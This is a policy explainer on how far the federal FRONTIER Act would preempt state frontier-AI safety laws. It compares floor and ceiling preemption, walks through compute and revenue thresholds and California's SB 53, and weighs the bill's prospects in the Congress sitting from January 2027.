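Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. States may require more than a federal law does if that law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Most opposition to the FRONTIER Act's predecessor concerned this choice.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that twelve days later, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter",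 according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft also included whistleblower protections, listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the sponsors left those protections out of the July bill.

The FRONTIER Act replaced the freeze with a narrower limit on state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. King describes the clause as displacing new state laws, but Rep. Trahan's office said it targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

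The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have left some developers with fewer duties than they have now. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. California requires it to publish and follow a framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. Under the Act, it would not count as large, so it would only have to report on its models and serious incidents, and California could no longer require more.

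The ceiling would also cover developers that have no duties under the bill, because the preemption clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. If a company built a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would not require it to have a safety plan, and no state could either. Existing state laws use much the same threshold, so this would make no difference at first, but states would lose the power to lower it.

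The bill could also override state laws before anything replaces them. Frameworks and audits would become mandatory a year after the bill became law, but the bill doesn't delay the preemption clause. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws until the federal rules were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

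Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". Under this approach, state laws that protected people better than the federal law would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

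Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". That could be difficult to decide because a law may be stricter in one respect and looser in another. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the federal FRONTIER Act, but it requires frameworks from some companies that the federal bill would exempt. A court that compared the laws as a whole could uphold or strike down all of SB 53. If it compared them rule by rule, the faster federal deadline and the wider Californian duty could both apply. ARI's blueprint suggests a simpler arrangement, in which a developer that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter.

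Companies want a ceiling mainly so that they would not have to follow different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The count covers AI laws of every kind, but only three states have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks. Those three laws have similar requirements, so the extra cost of following all of them is probably small.

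A federal floor is enough to create a universal baseline. Every developer the federal law covered would have to meet the same minimum, and a stricter law in Illinois would not weaken it. A ceiling would make requirements uniform across states, which helps companies, but it would stop states from correcting a federal rule that was too weak or covered too few developers. A ceiling would be easier to justify if the federal standard were demanding and the regulator could keep it up to date. Congress might also have to include a ceiling to win enough votes for any baseline.

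The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In February it told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. An executive order of December 2025 also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. These measures could weaken state protections and would not replace them with a federal minimum.

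### The Congress that sits from January 2027

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would normally need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

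Crowell & Moring see chances for the parties to agree but think divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, which would make a floor more likely in the House and a veto harder to avoid. The states may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more of them in November.
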